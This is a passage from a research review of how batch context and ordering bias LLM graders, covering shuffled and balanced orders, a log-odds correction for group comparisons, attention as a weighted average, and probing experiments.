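The studies agree less about recency. With Claude's weights, a proposal with a 50 percent chance of acceptance after three rejections would have an average chance of about 31 percent after three verdicts that were equally likely to go either way. A run of rejections should therefore matter much more at the end of a conversation than at the start. But Temkit found almost no difference between putting five "no" verdicts at the start and putting them at the end. By the formula for the bias score, moving them to the end raised "yes" verdicts by 3 percentage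 points, in the expected direction but far too small to be significant.

The difference may come from the models, since Temkit ran this test only on GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. It may also come from the verdicts, which Temkit wrote in advance and Li and Ding's graders produced themselves. A direct test would have the same grader read a transcript of its own earlier batch and a copy with some of the verdicts moved.

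### Ranking from shuffled batches

Many users of LLM graders shuffle the items, grade them repeatedly and average the results. Li and Ding show that this is usually sound for ranking. Over many shuffles, each proposal appears about equally often in every position and after every other proposal, so context affects all of them in nearly the same way. Better proposals therefore get higher acceptance rates.

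The match is inexact because a proposal can never follow itself, so the best proposal follows slightly weaker proposals, on average, than the others do. Li and Ding's proof covers graders that respond to one earlier verdict, and it requires the expected acceptance rates of the two best proposals to differ by more than a margin that shrinks as the batch grows. With Gemini's estimates and 30 proposals, that margin is about 2.3 percentage points. The proof uses a worst case, so averaging may also work for closer proposals.

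A balanced ordering can reduce the number of batches needed. In a Williams square, a design from 1949, every item appears once in every position and comes right after every other item exactly once. For four essays, these orders work:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Random shuffles only approximate this balance, and only after many batches. Li and Ding simulated choosing the best of six items, and balanced orders raised the success rate by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points when the grader behaved like Claude. They produced no detectable gain with a grader like Gemini, because its acceptance rate hardly depended on position. The advantage should shrink in larger batches, since most of it comes from the first position.

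### Comparing groups from shuffled batches

Averaging is riskier when comparing the quality of two groups of items, such as answers from two versions of a chatbot, because log-odds convert to chances of acceptance along a curve. Suppose group A has two proposals with log-odds of −3 and +1, and group B has two at −1. The average is −1 in both groups. But group A's chances of acceptance are about 5 and 73 percent, which average 39 percent, while both of group B's are 27 percent. Group A looks 12 points better only because its proposals are more varied.

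If the average were +1 instead of −1, the more varied group would look worse by the same amount. Both errors can occur without any order effects. Order effects change the size of the error by moving the proposals along the curve, but shuffling the proposals cannot remove the error.

Adding batches can make a statistical test more likely to report a difference that doesn't exist. In one simulation, Li and Ding compared two groups of 15 items with the same average quality but different spreads (standard deviations of 1.27 and 0.11). A test that should wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time did so 18.1 percent of the time with 30 batches and 54.9 percent with 150. This happens because the error stays the same size as batches are added, while the random noise that might have hidden it shrinks. Balanced orders did not help. With 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher average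 in 98.1 percent of simulations with random shuffles and 98.5 percent with balanced orders.

Li and Ding's correction fits their formula to the shuffled verdicts, estimates θ for every item, and compares the average θ of the two groups. In the same simulation, the standard test based on the formula gave false positives 3.8 to 5.5 percent of the time. A version that measures uncertainty by resampling whole batches needed more data. Its false positive rate was 18.2 percent with 30 batches and 6.0 to 8.2 percent with more batches. When the groups really differed but had equal spreads, the plain average and the formula detected the difference about equally often.

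The correction also worked when the formula was slightly wrong. Li and Ding simulated a grader with Claude's three-verdict memory and fitted a formula that included only one verdict. With the correction, false positives fell to about 6 percent at 90 or more batches, while plain averages produced a rate that rose from 26.0 percent at 30 batches to 70.5 percent at 150.

Whether the plain average is an error depends on the question, though. Acceptance rates are the right measure of which group would have more proposals accepted, and group A in the example would have more. The correction is for someone who wants to compare average quality and believes log-odds measure it evenly. On that scale, the step from 50 to 73 percent counts as much as the step from 95 to 98 percent.

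### The correction on real data

Li and Ding also applied both methods to a real comparison of two statistical techniques. Each technique had produced candidate links between terms in statistics papers, such as "false" and "discovery". The three graders judged 30 links, 15 from each technique, in 160 shuffled batches. A 2020 study, in which people assessed the links, had favoured one of the techniques.

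GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts agreed with the human assessment under both the acceptance-rate analysis and the formula. Claude's acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the methods, but the formula strongly favoured the method favoured by the human assessment. Gemini's acceptance rates favoured the other method by 3.8 percentage points (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²), but the formula showed no significant difference.

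This is a useful illustration of the correction but weak evidence that it gives the right answer. Li co-wrote the 2020 study, which introduced the method that its own human assessment favoured. Gemini also gave 60 percent of the links the same verdict in every batch. Such links have no finite log-odds estimate, so Li and Ding had to add an assumption about how extreme the values could plausibly be. With so many unanimous links, the result may depend heavily on that assumption.

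The same approach can be used for other biases. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a statistical framework that estimates a grader's preference for longer answers along with the differences between the systems being compared. Li and Ding's version applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. Scores from 0 to 10 would need a different formula and a new calculation of the size of the error in group comparisons.

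## Whether a language model forms an average of its batch

A language model and a person can give similar scores for different reasons. The grading experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so even a perfect match with one of the human formulas would not show that the model averages anything.

Human context effects also don't always appear in models. In a study by Tversky and Gati, people rated a minor country as more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (Uprety, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with eight models in 96 combinations of model, wording and randomness setting. The two criteria were that the model showed the human bias when it saw one order at a time, and no bias when it saw both orders in one prompt. The paper reports that nine combinations met both criteria,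 but it lists only eight. With the significance test it used, about five of the 96 would show the human bias by chance. The models are old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human bias carries over to models.

### Attention as a weighted average

There is one sense in which language models certainly do average. Most of them use attention, an operation that gathers information from the text so far. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines its output as a weighted sum. At each position in the text, the model computes a query, which represents the information relevant there, and compares it with a key for every position it can read. A better match gives a higher match score s, and the scores determine the weights:

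a<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σe<sup>s</sup>

output = Σa<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>

Here v<sub>i</sub>, the value, is the content that position i contributes. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average. Dividing by the total resembles divisive normalisation, but it scales the weights, not the ratings.

Suppose each of three essays took up one position, and the value at that position were a single number for the essay's quality. The values are 9, 6 and 3, so their average is 6. The model is about to score the third essay.

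| Match scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.0 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.79 | 4.0 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 | 3.1 |

Attention produces the set's average only if all three essays match equally well. In the second row, the output is what hierarchical encoding would give with a pull of about 0.32. In the third row, the first essay counts for more than the second, perhaps because it covers the same topic as the target. In the last row, the neighbours hardly affect the output. Training rewards a model for attending to whatever helps it predict the text, and what helps it predict the third essay's score is mostly the third essay itself.

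In a real model, an essay takes up hundreds of positions, each value is a long list of numbers, and every layer runs many attention operations in parallel. Later layers can also subtract one result from another. If one operation returns 3 for the target and another returns an average of 6 for the whole set, the model can compute that the target is 3 points below average and lower the target's score further. Hierarchical encoding and contrast with the average both require an average, so the use of attention does not favour either account.

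Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives conditions under which the weighted average is also a good estimate. Suppose the relevant information is at one of several positions, but which one is uncertain. If the weights equal the probabilities that each position is the right one, the output is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Whether trained models meet such conditions is an open question. Uncertainty about position also differs from the uncertainty in Brady and Alvarez's account, where people know which circle to report but remember its size poorly. Chedid's result would explain why a grader blends essays only if there were uncertainty about which essay it was scoring.

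### Lists and alternating prompts

Because a language model reads left to right, attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. With equal weights, the first essay's position would hold 9, the second's would hold 7.5, the average of the first two essays, and the third's would hold 6, the average of all three. These are running averages, so only the last essay's position would hold the average of the whole set.

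The scores come later in the text, so the layout of the prompt determines which essays can affect each score. The table compares a list of three essays with a prompt that alternates essays and scores.

| Score the model is writing | What it can read in a list | What it can read in an alternating prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three essays | Essay 1 |
| Second | All three essays and the first score | Essays 1 and 2 and the first score |
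| Third | All three essays and two scores | All three essays and two scores |

The grader can compare the first essay with the rest of the set only if it receives the essays as a list. By the time it grades the last essay, the two prompts contain the same material, arranged differently.

The first score is therefore a good test of whether the grader uses an average of the set. An experimenter could replace the last essay in a list with a much better one and see whether the first essay's score changes. If the score stays the same, the grader is not using an average of the whole batch to set it. A change would be ambiguous, because the grader may be using an average or may only be comparing the first essay with the best one in the list.

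### Tests of averaging in models

No one appears to have published an experiment that tests a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, on the average size, expression or attractiveness of a group. No one appears to have looked for a batch's average in the internal activity of an LLM grader either. The available evidence comes from research on related questions.

Suresh and Ward (2021), in *Visual ensemble representations in Deep Neural Networks trained for natural object recognition*, investigated whether object-recognition networks represent properties such as average size, but those networks do not grade text. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 15 image encoders and 30 larger models on visual grouping, the way people see nearby or similar marks as belonging together. Grouping matters here because it determines which circles influence a person's memory of another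 circle. Human-like grouping in one task did not generalise to others, so a model that averaged circles as people do might still not average essays.

Language models can estimate an average when asked. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight models lists of two to five numbers, with up to 15 significant digits in the answer. The models gave the exact mean 33 to 56 percent of the time with little or no written reasoning, and 63 to 74 percent with extensive reasoning. The models found the smallest or largest number in a list at least 96 percent of the time, even without reasoning.

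Most of the wrong means were probably close. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the lowest rate of exact answers, but by Kreitner and colleagues' measure of relative error, its wrong answers were still correct to between five and six digits on average, far more precision than a 10-point scale needs. However, the models are better at picking out a member of a list than at averaging it, whereas Ariely's observers could judge the average but not recognise the members. The comparison is loose, since a model has to calculate an exact mean but only has to copy a maximum. The task also doesn't show that a model computes an average without being asked, as ensemble perception would require.

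Numbers may be especially easy for attention to average. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that a simple linear formula can recover a number's value from a model's internal activity, and that editing this activity changes the model's answers to addition problems. If a model represents numbers along a line, the average of its representations of 4 and 8 lies where 6 does. Earlier scores are already numbers, but an essay has no number until someone scores it, so a pull toward the average of past scores is easier to explain this way than a pull toward the average quality of the essays.

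The closest behavioural evidence comes from *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025), in which nine models estimated quantities such as the ratio of two lines' lengths or the duration of a conversation. As in an alternating prompt, each model could see earlier trials and its own answers. Like people in similar experiments, models such as Llama-4 Maverick gave estimates biased toward the centre of the range. Ma and colleagues describe this with a formula like the one for hierarchical encoding, except that w weights the value the model expects instead of a batch average.

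They then made five changes that should increase w if the models handle uncertainty sensibly, such as blurring the images or showing a longer history. In 23 of 27 combinations of model and task, w rose or held steady more often than it fell. This fits the idea that a less certain judge relies more on the group. But one of the five changes was an explicit instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer, and another added the range of recent values to the prompt.

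The stated range also provides evidence that a model need not average items for context to shift its estimates. When Ma and colleagues gave models a deliberately misleading range, the models' errors grew, so a sentence in the prompt can pull estimates toward a value that is not the average of any items the model has seen. They emphasise that their results concern behaviour and that explaining the mechanism would take further work.

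### Looking inside the grader

Researchers can look for an averaging mechanism with a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some quantity from an LLM's internal activity. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) uses probes to recover the number a model is about to write, including the mean of the answers it might give. This mean is taken over possible answers to one question, not over a set of items.

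Probes can also recover the quality of a text. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, trained probes on two families of models while the models scored summaries. The probes usually agreed with expert ratings better than the models' own scores did. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a much larger gap for choices between two answers. On a test set where the worse answer looks better, 50 models agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time on average, while probes reached 84.6 percent. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6 percent. But probes had no advantage on two tasks where the models scored one answer at a time.

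Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activity of 41 models to find where in the layers the verdict could be changed. When models chose between two answers, edits could first change the median model's verdict 58 percent of the way through its layers. When models scored a single answer, that point came 90 to 100 percent of the way through. Comparing answers and scoring one alone may therefore involve different computations, consistent with the distinction between evaluation modes. But the tasks also required different kinds of output, which could explain the difference.

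Any search for a batch average would need their work's distinction between information that is present in a model's activity and information that affects the verdict. Editing activity can also change a verdict even if the model does not normally rely on that activity. A probe that recovered the batch's average quality would be weak evidence, because the prompt contains all the essays and the average might be recoverable from them whether or not it affects the grade. A better experiment would edit the recovered average while leaving the essays unchanged. If raising the average raised the target's score, that would support hierarchical encoding, while a lower score would support contrast.

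### Imprecise recall and text kept in the prompt

Hierarchical encoding attributes the human pull toward the average to poor memory. Alvarez (2011) describes ensembles as taking advantage of redundancy by representing a collection as a whole instead of as individuals. The cheerleader effect may also depend on memory, since Hsieh and colleagues found a significant effect only after the pictures had disappeared. A language model has the full text of every essay in its context when it writes a score. If poor recall is the whole reason for the pull, a model grading a short batch should show little of it.

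*The Whole Warps the Parts* (Corbett and Anthony, 2026) suggests that the effect of neighbouring items on people's judgements also depends on knowing which item to judge. In its experiment, 23 people saw nine circles for half a second. The target was always 1.05 degrees of visual angle across, and its neighbours averaged either 0.85 or 1.25 degrees. When a cue marked the target's position in advance, people judged it 0.026 degrees smaller among the larger circles than among the smaller ones, a contrast effect. When the cue came afterwards, the shift was in the same direction and was significant once the researchers added data from an earlier group of 24 people. With no cue, people said whether a test circle had appeared anywhere in the display, and the sizes they accepted shifted 0.140 degrees toward the neighbours' average. The same pattern appeared with charts of company valuations and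 vote counts.

Corbett and Anthony conclude that the pull appears when people don't know which item matters. But people were also asked a different question when there was no cue, and correct answers to that question would produce a similar shift. Only the set of smaller circles included a circle of 0.8 degrees, and only the set of larger circles included one of 1.3 degrees. Someone with perfect memory would therefore accept sizes centred about 0.1 degrees higher after seeing the set of larger circles.

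The results with a cue are more relevant to grading, because a prompt normally specifies which essay each score is for. Those results showed contrast, as did most of the controlled LLM experiments. The similarity is only in the direction of the effect, because glimpsing nine circles has little else in common with grading a page of essays.

A model may use text poorly even when it still has access to it. Temkit cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models relied too heavily on the beginning and end of long prompts and used the middle less well. Something like imprecise recall could therefore occur in a long batch, and it should be worst for essays in the middle. An experimenter could test this by repeating the target essay just before asking for its score. If the pull disappeared, poor access to the text was probably the cause.

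A pull toward the batch average that persisted in this test could still come from averaging. Even with the essay in view, a grader may be unsure whether it deserves a 5 or a 7. The best weight for the batch average depends on the size of the grader's error, not its source, so a grader that handled this uncertainty well would move its score toward that average even if it had forgotten nothing.

### Other causes that could look like averaging

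There are two good reasons to expect human-like context effects in models. Models learn from text that people wrote, including reviews and marks, and developers often train them further on human preferences. Comparison also helps any judge, human or not, who is unsure what a 7 means. But these are reasons to expect comparison in general, which a model can do without forming an average. Written reviews also seldom mention the other work the reviewer had just read, so a model may have little opportunity to learn how that work affected the verdict.

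Some of the observed effects may have simpler causes than averaging. For example, a model might repeat its earlier scores, which would look like assimilation. Suppose it has given one essay a 3 and another a 9, and the next deserves a 5. A pull toward the average would make a 6 more likely, while repetition would make a 3 or a 9 more likely.

A model might also tend towards a certain mix of acceptances and rejections. This would look like contrast, because the model would become more likely to reject a proposal after accepting several. The weights that Li and Ding estimated are evidence against a simple quota, since recent verdicts mattered most. A more direct test would replace an earlier proposal that the model barely accepted with an excellent one that it also accepts. This raises the average quality without changing the mix of verdicts. If the model is then less likely to accept the target,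 it is responding to the quality of the neighbouring proposals and not only to the number of acceptances.

Finally, a model might spread its scores over the whole scale, as range-frequency theory describes for people. This also resembles contrast, because it pushes good and bad essays apart. The two produce different scores when the range changes but the average does not. For example, an essay of quality 6 could appear with essays of quality 5 and 4, or with essays of quality 9 and 0. Both sets average 5, so contrast with the average, at a strength of 0.2, would give the essay 6.2 in either set. A model that stretched each set to fill a 10-point scale would give it 10 in the first set and about 6.7 in the second.
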